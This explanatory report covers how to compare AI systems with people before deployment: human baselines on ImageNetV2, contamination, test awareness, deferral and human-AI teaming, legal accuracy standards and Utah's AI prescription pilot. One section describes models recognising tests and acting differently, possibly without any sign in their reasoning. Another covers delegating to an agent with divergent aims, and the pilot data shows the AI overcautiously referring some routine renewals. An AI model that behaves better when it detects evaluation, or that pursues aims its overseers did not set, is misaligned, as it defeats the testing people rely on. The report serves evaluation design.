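A developer who tested only the AI might blame it for the whole 15-point drop. The human scores suggest that about 8 of those points come from harder messages and 7 from a weakness of the AI. If the human and AI scores had both fallen to 77%, the parity claim would still hold. If the service would hire local moderators in the new country, those moderators should judge both sets of messages.

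Each drop is a difference between two uncertain scores, so comparing drops takes a lot of data. With 200 messages in each set, the 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 1,000 messages in each set.

Human scores also show whether the new cases are a fair test. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, measured the severity of blur, noise and other distortions in photographs by how much they reduced human accuracy. In 11 of 65 combinations of distortion and strength, people did not do clearly better than chance. Failing on those images doesn't show that a model is worse than people. The messaging service would have the same problem if it tested its moderators on messages in a language they can't read.

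### ImageNet, collected twice

The classic study of this kind used ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which He and colleagues claimed to beat a human in 2015. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set, ImageNetV2, by closely following the original collection process. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on the original test set. Without human scores, it was hard to tell whether the models were fragile or the new photographs were harder.

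Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, measured both. Five people labelled 1,000 photographs from each set, shuffled together, and could choose any of the 1,000 categories. About a fifth of the photographs had more than one valid label, so the researchers accepted any label their reviewers judged correct.

| | Original ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points, before rounding |
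|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | 5.3 |
| FixRes, the best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Five people | 91.9% to 97.3% | 91.1% to 96.7% | −0.5 to 0.9 |

The new photographs were barely harder for people, so the difficulty of the photographs doesn't explain most of the networks' drop in accuracy. FixRes made more than twice as many mistakes on the new photographs as on the originals, while the error rate of the person who was most accurate on the original set rose only from 2.7% to 3.5%. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) concludes that an ideal model should show no large gap in accuracy between two correctly labelled sets on which people do equally well.

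The five people had co-written the study and trained for the task with a labelling guide that covered 431 categories. Three of them had also helped to annotate the test photographs, but then stayed away from the data for six months. Memory probably doesn't explain the result, because the two who had never seen the photographs were just as steady, with drops of 0.9 and 0.7 points. The study leaves open whether untrained people would be as steady.

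The way answers were scored explains part of the drop that Recht and colleagues found. When Shankar and colleagues accepted every valid label, the models' drops shrank to between 5 and 8 points. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) later tested 315 models in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. They allowed each model as many guesses as a photograph had valid labels, and also found a much smaller gap.

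Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reported in *When does dough become a bagel?* that two newer models scored 97.8% and 98.6% on the original photographs that Shankar's team had used, compared with 97.4% for the best person. That person still did slightly better on objects, scoring 99.0% against the models' 98.1% and 98.8%. They also checked 100 of one model's apparent mistakes on ImageNetV2 and found that 47 were correct answers or had faulty labels, a similar share to the 44% on the original photographs.

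Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, have since relabelled the 50,000 original test photographs and judged about 12% of the old labels wrong. On the new labels, the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scored 77.6% and the best specialised classifier 91.4%. They didn't measure human accuracy, so these scores can't show whether either model matches it.

Volkov and colleagues also estimate that many of ImageNetV2's labels are wrong. When GPT-5.4 and a second model gave the same answer, that answer conflicted with the corrected labels on 4.7% of the original photographs and with ImageNetV2's labels on 11.2% of the new ones. The researchers attribute the excess to wrong labels, assuming that the models are equally reliable on both sets. But whether the models are equally reliable is the question in dispute, so some of the excess could be the models' mistakes.

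In a newer comparison, Li and colleagues invented six strange distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. They asked 19 people in a laboratory and 58 vision models to sort the distorted images into 16 broad categories. The best model clearly beat the best person on three distortions and roughly equalled them on the other three, though people still beat every model on the strongest version of one distortion. Picking the best of 58 models separately for each distortion favours the models, and people saw each picture for only 2.5 seconds. Even so, the 2020 finding that people, unlike machines, cope with unfamiliar images is no longer a safe generalisation.

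Whether an image is unfamiliar to a model also depends on the training data. Li and colleagues designed new distortions because training sets drawn from the web already contain plenty of blur and noise. When they trained one model on their own distortions, its accuracy on the mosaics rose from 45% to 81%. An unchanged benchmark can therefore stop testing for distribution shift once models are trained on images like the ones in it.

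### Speech recognition after its parity claim

Xiong and colleagues' 2016 parity claim rested on recorded American phone calls. Beaver collected word error rates from later tests on other recordings:

| Recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Phone-call benchmark, 2016 | 5.8% |
| YouTube clips, 2022 | 10–14% |
| Podcasts with native speakers, 2020 | 14–18% |
| Non-native speakers, 2021 | 32–59% |
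| People with self-reported speech disorders, 2021 | 78–89% |

Beaver calls the parity claim "an uncashed check" for many users. At the error rates for non-native speakers, a transcript can get every second or third word wrong, which would make it useless for deciding whether a voice message contains a threat.

However, the rows come from different studies of different systems, and Beaver gives no scores for human transcribers on these recordings. People also find some accents and disordered speech hard to follow. The table is good evidence that the 5.8% result didn't carry over to other speakers, but it can't show how far the systems fell behind people. The table is also several years old, and current systems may do considerably better.

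### A sepsis alarm at another hospital

Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, sells hospitals a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an area of 0.63 for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

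Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of these cases, although it raised an alert for 18% of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

The patients at the new site may have differed from those Epic used, but the definition of success also affected the result. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began. When they also included scores from the following three hours, the area rose to 0.80, within the range Epic had reported. By then, though, doctors may already have noticed the illness, and an alarm would be of little help. A hospital testing a model at its own site therefore needs to check when the model gives its answer as well as how often it is right.

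The study didn't score doctors on the same predictions, so it isn't a full comparison with people. It did look at whether patients got antibiotics in time. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received them in time, or 7% of all the sepsis cases. An alarm could have made the most difference for these patients.

### Questions the model has already seen

A benchmark can also overstate an AI's accuracy through contamination, which means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the AI's training data. Suppose someone had posted 30 of the 200 messages online with their verdicts, and the AI had learned them. If it got all 30 right, along with 140 of the other 170, it would score 85% overall, the same as the human, but only 82% on the messages it hadn't seen.

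Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination in MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are now well behind the strongest models.

The researchers first searched the web for 513 of the questions. They counted a question as contaminated if the search results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. The overall rate was 13.8%. In philosophy it was 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions. Finding a question online doesn't show that a model learned it or scored higher because of it. The researchers estimate that contamination added 3 to 5.4 points, depending on the category, but they calculated these figures by multiplying accuracy by the contamination rate and a fixed 0.4 instead of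 measuring the gain.

In another experiment, GPT-4o reworded 100 questions so that they described key people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy across the six models fell 7.0 points, from 61.5% to 54.5%. (A breakdown by subject gives an average drop of 11.5 points, though the two figures should match.) The drop was 19.8 points in both law and ethics. But nobody gave the reworded questions to people. Indirect questions may be harder even for someone who has never seen the originals, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from memorisation and how much from added difficulty.

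The last experiment asked models to fill in a hidden part of each question, which was a wrong answer option in one version and a long word from the question in the other. On average, models reproduced the exact word or at least half of the option for 72.5% of the questions. This is probably far more than they had memorised. Someone who has never seen a question can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and if three of the options are 10, 20 and 40, the fourth may well be 30. The study needed a set of new questions to show how often models guess correctly without having seen the text.

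Contamination doesn't always raise scores. Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs were also in its training set, each with a different label there. When they retrained a model without the duplicates, its accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.5% to 89.4%.

Testing a model on questions written after its training is a more direct remedy for contamination than looking for traces of old questions. After its Astra model scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI worried about contamination and built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two undisclosed flaws, which it couldn't have learned about from published reports.

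### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, even if every question is new. OpenAI treats this awareness as a form of "metagaming", in which a model reasons about grading or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. The AI message reviewer might recognise a test from 200 neatly formatted messages, half of them threats, and review them more carefully than an ordinary queue.

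Researchers often look for signs of test awareness in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible in that reasoning, so a model that shows no signs could still be aware of the test. In a September note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company accepts that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and advises reading that result alongside the card's findings on test awareness.

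Models can also make the opposite mistake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

The messaging service can check for test awareness by putting some benchmark messages into the AI's normal queue, in the normal format, and comparing the verdicts. If the AI catches 90% of the threats in the test but 80% of the same threats in the queue, the setting is affecting its judgment. Moderators need the same check, because people can also perform better under test conditions. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment missed fewer cancers when they knew they were in a study.

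### Five tests before deployment

The service can test for these problems in five ways, with moderators judging the same messages each time. Each test can rule out a problem only to within its margin of error.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample from the intended setting | A large drop on the messages the service receives now | Failures on rare kinds of message |
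| Messages from a later period | Scores that depend on old slang or memorised answers | Failures after changes that haven't happened yet |
| Messages from an outside site | Scores that depend on one site's users or records | Failures at sites that differ in other ways |
| Deliberate stress cases | The particular weaknesses they target | Weaknesses nobody thought of |
| Shadow run on live messages | Faults in the live system, and better behaviour in obvious tests | Changes that the AI's own verdicts will cause |

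A random sample is good for measuring false alarms but poor for measuring misses. At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 messages contain about ten threats. Even if the AI catches all ten, its true hit rate could be as low as 69%. The service therefore needs extra examples of threats from the same setting, such as ones found through police reports.

Messages from a later period should postdate the AI's training data and any tuning of its instructions. Someone also has to judge them under the current policy, or the test will miss concept drift. To test on an outside site, the service could ask another company to run the test on that company's own reports. A good result on one outside site shows little about sites in general, because it is a sample of one, just as one moderator is.

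Stress cases can reveal a weakness that rarely appears in a random sample. Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020) describes two AI systems that had scored slightly above people on a reading test. When researchers added an irrelevant but confusing sentence to each passage, AI systems repeatedly gave wrong answers. To test the message reviewers, the service could pay people to disguise threats and give them the same time and number of attempts to get past the moderators as to get past the AI. If 40% of the disguised threats get past the AI, that doesn't mean 40% of real ones will, because most senders don't try as hard.

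In a shadow run, the AI judges every live message, but only the moderators' verdicts take effect. The AI gets the same input as it would in real use, so nothing in the messages can reveal that its verdicts don't count. If the service treats the moderators' verdicts as the reference answers, every threat that only the AI catches will count as a false alarm. It should instead have a panel examine a random sample of the messages, including some that both the AI and the moderators passed.

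The moderators shouldn't see the AI's verdicts during the run, since these could influence their own. The run therefore can't show how well moderators would work with the AI's advice. It also can't show how senders would adapt to the AI, because they have nothing to adapt to until its verdicts take effect.

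## Choosing between the human, the AI and the two together

Even if the AI passes all five tests and judges messages as well as the moderators do, the service still has to choose which decisions the AI should make without a human checking first. It has four options. Moderators can decide alone, the AI can decide alone, moderators can decide after seeing the AI's verdict, or the AI can decide some messages and leave the rest to moderators. A parity test compares only the first two. Showing moderators the AI's verdict or dividing the messages may work better than either, though seeing the verdict can also make a moderator's judgment worse.

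### Dividing the messages

Suppose a moderator and an AI are each right on 90% of messages, and the AI gives a confidence score with each verdict. It is confident about 70% and unsure about the other 30%. Whenever it is unsure, it defers, which means it passes the case to a human instead of deciding it.

| | AI is confident (70%) | AI is unsure (30%) | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 97% | 74% | 90% |
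| Human alone | 92% | 85% | 90% |
| Deferral | 97% (AI decides) | 85% (human decides) | 93.4% |

In 10,000 messages, the AI or the moderators alone would make 1,000 mistakes. If the AI defers 3,000 of those messages to the moderators, it makes 210 mistakes on the 7,000 it keeps and they make 450 on the rest, for a total of 660. That is about a third fewer mistakes, with the moderators reviewing only 30% of the messages. An AI working alone would need to be 93.4% accurate to do as well, so an AI that only matches the moderators should not yet decide everything.

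The gain from deferral depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts whether it is right, and on how well the moderators handle the messages it defers. If the AI's confidence had nothing to do with whether it was right, the deferred messages would be a random 30%, and accuracy would stay at 90%. It would also stay at 90% if the moderators found the same messages hard as the AI did and got only 74% of them right. Deferral therefore works best when the human and the AI tend to err on different cases.

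The moderators' 85% could change once they see only doubtful messages. They would have more than three times as long for each message if the service kept all its staff, but they might tire or lose their sense of what an ordinary message looks like. Nobody would see any of the AI's 210 confident mistakes unless the service checked a random sample of the messages the AI decided. If a missed threat is much worse than a false alarm, the AI should have to be surer to clear a message than to flag one.

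### Knowing when it may be wrong

In *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making*, Li and Steyvers (2025) study metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well an AI's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration, by contrast, is how closely confidence matches accuracy on average. An AI that reports 90% confidence in every verdict and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which messages to defer.

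One measure of this sensitivity is again the area under the ROC curve (AUC), here applied to how well confidence scores separate the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The AI in the table is confident about 75% of its right answers and 21% of its wrong ones, which gives an AUC of about 0.77.

Li and Steyvers work out how accurate a person could be by following the AI whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. If the person has the same accuracy *h* on every case and the AI's overall accuracy is *a*, the combined accuracy is

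*h*[*a*Φ(*r*) + (1 − *a*)Φ(*r* + *d*)] + *a*[1 − Φ(*r*)]

Here *d* is the difference between the AI's average confidence when it is right and when it is wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale. The quantity *r* is [logit(*h*) − logit(*a*)]/*d* − *d*/2, where logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The first part of the formula covers the cases where the person keeps their own answer, and the last part covers those where they follow the AI.

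When a person who is right 90% of the time works with an AI that has 92% accuracy and an AUC of 0.60, their combined accuracy is 92.4%. With an AI that has 88% accuracy but an AUC of 0.85, it is 94.3%. The less accurate AI leads to a better combined result because it is easier to tell when to ignore it.

Li and Steyvers tested this on 110 people, who watched coloured dots move across a screen and picked the most common of four colours. Without help, they were right 55% of the time. They then saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AIs and could change their own answer.

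| AI's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The AI in the last row was no more accurate than people, yet it helped them more than most of the more accurate AIs did. However, few real systems are likely to have an AUC of 0.99. The participants also saw the right answer after every trial, so they could learn when to trust the AI, and moderators rarely get that feedback.

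### Counting the same evidence twice

Advice can do harm when the person and the AI rely on the same evidence. Suppose a message mentions the recipient's home address, which makes the odds of a real threat four times higher. A moderator who starts with odds of 1 to 9 (10%) notices the address and moves to 4 to 9 (31%). The AI then flags the message solely because of the same address. If the moderator treats the flag as new evidence and multiplies by four again, the odds become 16 to 9 (64%). Economists call this mistake correlation neglect.

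Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a model around it. The human and the AI each estimate an unknown number from a common pool of equally informative clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The human knows how reliable each estimate is but wrongly treats them as independent. If *p* is the strength of what everyone knew beforehand, *h* the strength of the human's evidence and *a* the strength of the AI's, the average squared errors are:

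- human alone: 1/(*p* + *h*)
- AI alone: 1/(*p* + *a*)
- human advised by the AI: 1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

The term with λ is the penalty for overlap. When *p* and *h* are equal, these are the best choices as the AI gets stronger:

| Overlap | Human alone is best if the AI has | Human with AI is best if the AI has | AI alone is best if the AI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | (never best) | up to 1.55 times the human's evidence | more than 1.55 times |
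| 67% | less than 0.68 times | 0.68 to 1.10 times | more than 1.10 times |
| 85% | less than the human's evidence | (never best) | more than the human's evidence |

With low or moderate overlap, the AI has to be better than the human by some margin before it should work alone. When overlap is severe (above 75% in this example), it should take over as soon as it passes human level, because consulting it only leads the human to count the same things twice. At exact parity, the advised human does best in the first two rows, but in the third, either the human or the AI alone does better than the advised human.

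A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with advice than without it, or worse than the AI alone. In this model, the only reason to remove the human is that people misuse the advice. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI improves and people don't get better at using it. That also assumes the AI can gather enough evidence to reach the threshold, which it may never do if it can't observe the deciding facts.

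A human and an AI can do much better together than either does alone if they use independent evidence. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, but if they use different evidence and both flag the patient, the chance is 83%. A service that could get two independent flags like these would have much stronger grounds for calling the police.

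### What happens when people get advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report Hedges' *g*, a difference in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

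When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Both patterns appeared in one of the studies, where the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. When identifying birds in pictures, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

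These results don't measure overlap, so they can't test the model's thresholds, but the loss from combining the two when the AI is better fits the model's prediction that a strong enough AI should work alone. The model also assumes that people know exactly how reliable the AI is, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues describe earlier research in which people relied on it too much or too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists neglected the overlap, as the model assumes, but they also gave the AI too little weight, which the model leaves out.

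*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) adds this undertrust to a similar model for classification. A stronger AI can lower the accuracy of someone who trusts it fully once more than half of its evidence overlaps with theirs. For someone who gives it half the proper trust, the cut-off is three quarters. Distrust therefore gives some protection against double-counting, although it also wastes good advice.

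Newer AI hasn't changed the average result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. On average, combinations again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the human and the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35). This second comparison is slightly biased against combinations in both analyses, because the better performer is chosen after the scores are known. When the human and the AI are nearly equal, the higher score may be due to luck.

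Some evidence supports dividing the work. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation. The earlier analysis found just three experiments that had assigned the parts in advance. Their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87.

The experiments may also underestimate how well people could learn to use advice. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study gave people 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. In studies that gave explanations of the AI's answers but no feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better performer alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the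 estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), though the interval included zero. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain this. The messaging service could test the effect of feedback by regularly giving it to half of its moderators on messages with known outcomes.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that researchers should focus on testing teams of people and AI. They believe that testing AI against people steers developers towards replacing people and away from useful skills such as asking questions and expressing uncertainty. They acknowledge that tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, but say researchers can share facilities and save these tests for systems close to deployment, after cheaper tests of the AI alone.

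The messaging service needs to test its moderators working with the AI, since their separate scores don't predict the joint one. But research on teams often leaves out a score for the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in *AutoAnalysis* included one. The others can show whether AI helps people, but not whether people help the AI. Kulveit and colleagues' proposed trial on software faults would avoid this problem by comparing people alone, AI alone and two ways of working together.

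### Reasons to ask for more than parity

A common reason to set the bar above human level is that an AI repeats its mistakes, as with the slang term for a gun. But the service can fix a mistake in every copy of the AI with one correction, while correcting 20 people is much harder. This argument holds only if the service finds the mistake before many people get hurt, so it is weakest for rare and severe errors.

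Test results are also uncertain. With a margin of error of five points, the service could be nearly sure that the AI was at least as good as the moderators only if the AI scored about five points higher. But requiring that lead favours whoever already has the job. If the AI had been there first, the same rule would have kept the moderators out until they scored about five points higher than the AI. The extra caution makes sense if the change is hard to reverse, for instance because the service would dismiss its moderators and lose their experience.

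Accountability is a separate concern. A manager can question a moderator about a bad decision, and retrain or dismiss them. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) notes that one might demand higher performance from AI because its decisions can be hard to contest. But greater accuracy doesn't make an AI more accountable. Someone wrongly blocked by a 99% accurate system needs an appeal just as much as someone wrongly blocked by a 90% accurate one. The service should therefore name a responsible person, keep records and offer appeals, however accurate the AI is.

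People may also have a right to know why the service blocked them or reported them to the police. The stated reasons aren't always the real ones, since a moderator may decide on instinct and find a justification later, and a language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached the verdict. In either case, the service can at least identify the rule and the words that broke it, so that the sender can dispute the decision. Higher accuracy does little to make up for a service's inability to do this.

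### Reasons to accept parity or less

An AI that is no better than people on average may still be more consistent. Two moderators can give opposite verdicts on the same message, and so can one moderator on different days. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted simple formulas to clinicians' past judgments and found that the formulas usually diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians did. The formulas applied each clinician's usual reasoning without the lapses, but this consistency doesn't help when the reasoning itself is wrong.

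Goldberg's study is one of many comparing clinicians with formulas. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies of predictions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would break parole. In nearly all of them, simple statistical rules did at least as well as the experts. William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that the rules were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%.

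This record is good evidence against assuming that a human check always adds accuracy, but weaker evidence for trusting any particular AI, because the rules mostly used a few known facts to predict a clearly defined outcome, and anyone could inspect them. Meehl also recognised that people can notice decisive facts that a rule ignores. A formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. However, experts tend to see such exceptions too often. The service could test its moderators by recording every time they overrule the AI and checking how often they were right.

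Cost can justify using an AI that is worse than people if it lets the service review more messages. Suppose the service receives 10,000 reports, including 100 threats, but can only afford to have people read 2,000 of them, chosen at random. With a hit rate of 80%, the moderators would catch about 16 threats. An AI with a hit rate of 70% that read everything would catch 70. If it wrongly flagged 20% of harmless messages, it would also raise 1,980 false alarms, compared with the moderators' 198, and the service would need a way to handle them. Critics could also object that the company keeps the savings while its users suffer from the mistakes. The company could respond by spending some of the savings on appeals and on reviewing doubtful messages.

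The case for accepting a lower standard from AI is strongest where no qualified person is available. In the medical study by Wu and colleagues, doing nothing was riskier than following any of the AI systems tested. For a patient who can't see a doctor, an AI worse than a doctor may still be much better than nothing. However, shortages of doctors or moderators are often due to budgets, and a cheap AI makes it easier never to hire them. A lower standard adopted because of a shortage should therefore have an end date.

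### When an accurate AI has different aims

All of these arguments are about how often the AI is right. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should delegate to an agent whose goals may differ from their own. They consider the agent's accuracy, how closely its values match the person's, and its reach, meaning the problems and actions available to it.

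In one example, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. If she decides, she always opens it and gains 2 on average. Bob can first learn one value that isn't in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would earn her 2.33 on average, so she should let him decide. But Bob has interests of his own. Half the time he gets an extra 4 for opening the box, and half the time he loses 3 for opening it. He then earns Alice only 1.92 on average, so she should decide for herself, even though he knows more.

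Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, someone willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent must expect to agree almost completely with its preferences after learning its beliefs and aims. Delegating only one kind of decision requires much less expected agreement. For example, people use financial advisers who charge more than they would like, because the advice is worth it.

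This is a reason for the messaging service to grant autonomy separately for each kind of decision. An AI that slightly favours keeping users active might be acceptable for hiding spam but not for deciding whether to warn a possible victim. If it could also suspend accounts or contact the police, a small difference in aims could do more harm. Herrmann and colleagues treat both parties as perfectly consistent decision-makers, which neither people nor language models are. The service would also have to estimate how far the AI's aims differ from its own, and a parity test on 200 messages gives little information about that.

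### Two legal standards

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that accuracy means how well a system does its intended job, not just its share of correct answers. The Act sets no numerical threshold and doesn't mention parity with people. Developers must choose their measures, justify them and document the results, including those for the groups of people concerned. European standards bodies are drafting more detailed guidance, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedure and leave the hard choices to developers.

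The right level of accuracy depends on the use. A system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups for skin cancer should do better than dermatologists, while one that only supports family doctors could reasonably do less well. The Act also requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, so accuracy alone isn't enough.

The accuracy rule doesn't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices, the rule applies from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *new application dates high risk ai system rules*. A private company's message reviewer would probably not count as high-risk.

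Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles.

A careful and competent driver is safer than the average one. Suppose that human drivers have 100 crashes in 100 million miles, and that drunk, tired or distracted drivers cause 30 of them in 5 million of those miles. The other drivers then have 70 crashes in 95 million miles, or about 74 per 100 million. A self-driving car with 90 crashes per 100 million miles would crash less often than the average driver but would not meet the standard of a careful and competent one.

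The British standard is easier to test than the European one because it specifies whom to compare the machine with. People must still decide which drivers count as careful, which crashes to include and how much evidence is enough. The European wording can cover systems that have no human equivalent, but it gives a developer much more room to call a weak result appropriate. Most of the British system isn't in force yet. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027.

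## Extending autonomy in stages

The messaging service doesn't have to settle all at once how much its AI may decide. After a shadow run, it can start with a moderator approving every verdict and remove checks as the evidence builds up. The usual sequence has three stages:

| Stage | What a person checks | What a mistake can do first |
|---|---|---|
| Review before action | Every verdict, before it takes effect | Nothing, if the moderator catches it |
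| Review afterwards | Every verdict, soon after it takes effect | Cause harm until the review |
| Sampled audit | A small share of verdicts | Cause harm until someone complains or an audit happens to include it |

Review afterwards makes sense only for actions that the service can reverse. A moderator can restore a hidden message the next morning but can't undo a visit by armed police. The service could therefore let the AI hide spam and have moderators audit a sample of those decisions afterwards, while still requiring a moderator to approve each report to the police before it is sent.

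Before starting, the service should write down which results will allow the AI to move to the next stage. It might require 1,000 reviewed verdicts, a hit rate within the non-inferiority margin, and no missed severe threats. It also has to fix the number of cases in advance, because checking the figures every month and moving on the first time they are good enough gives a poor AI many chances to pass. If the AI has a 5% chance of passing by luck each month, and the months are independent, it has a 46% chance of passing at least once in a year.

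Returning to an earlier stage should require less evidence than advancing to the next one, because an unnecessary review takes some staff time, while an unnoticed failure can get someone hurt. One severe miss might be enough to justify going back. Closer review should also return for a while after a new model version, a new policy or a move to a new country, since the earlier results came from a different system or different messages.

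### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is trying this sequence with prescriptions. Doctronic, a company with a health chatbot, offers to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. A patient proves their identity, photographs the medicine's label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The AI either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. The service covers about 190 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may not handle controlled substances, change a treatment or start a new one.

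State law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah had to promise not to enforce some of its rules against the company. Both sides signed the deal in October 2025, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026. The text, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), runs for 12 months with one possible extension of up to 12 more. It sets out three phases:

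- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every renewal afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Later descriptions differ from the signed text. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) puts the limits at 250 and 1,000 requests in each group of medicines, which would mean far more review than the signed text requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases, which would mean far less.

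The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. Under the state's general rules for such pilots, in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies should also publish the results that triggered each change of phase and compare how often the AI disagrees with doctors to a measured rate of disagreement between doctors. The rules don't specify how large a gap would stop a pilot from moving to the next phase.

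### What the 91% and the 97% count

In May the state published results for the first five months. News reports have quoted both 91% and 97% as the rate at which doctors agreed with the AI. Both figures come from the state's data sheet and cover only the requests that the AI recommended renewing.

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. When the AI sent a request to a doctor, the doctor found this appropriate 69% of the time and overcautious 31% of the time. In 100 typical requests, that makes:

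| | Doctor agreed with the AI | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 66 | 6 (wanted more information) |
| AI sent the request to a doctor | 19 | 9 (saw no need) |

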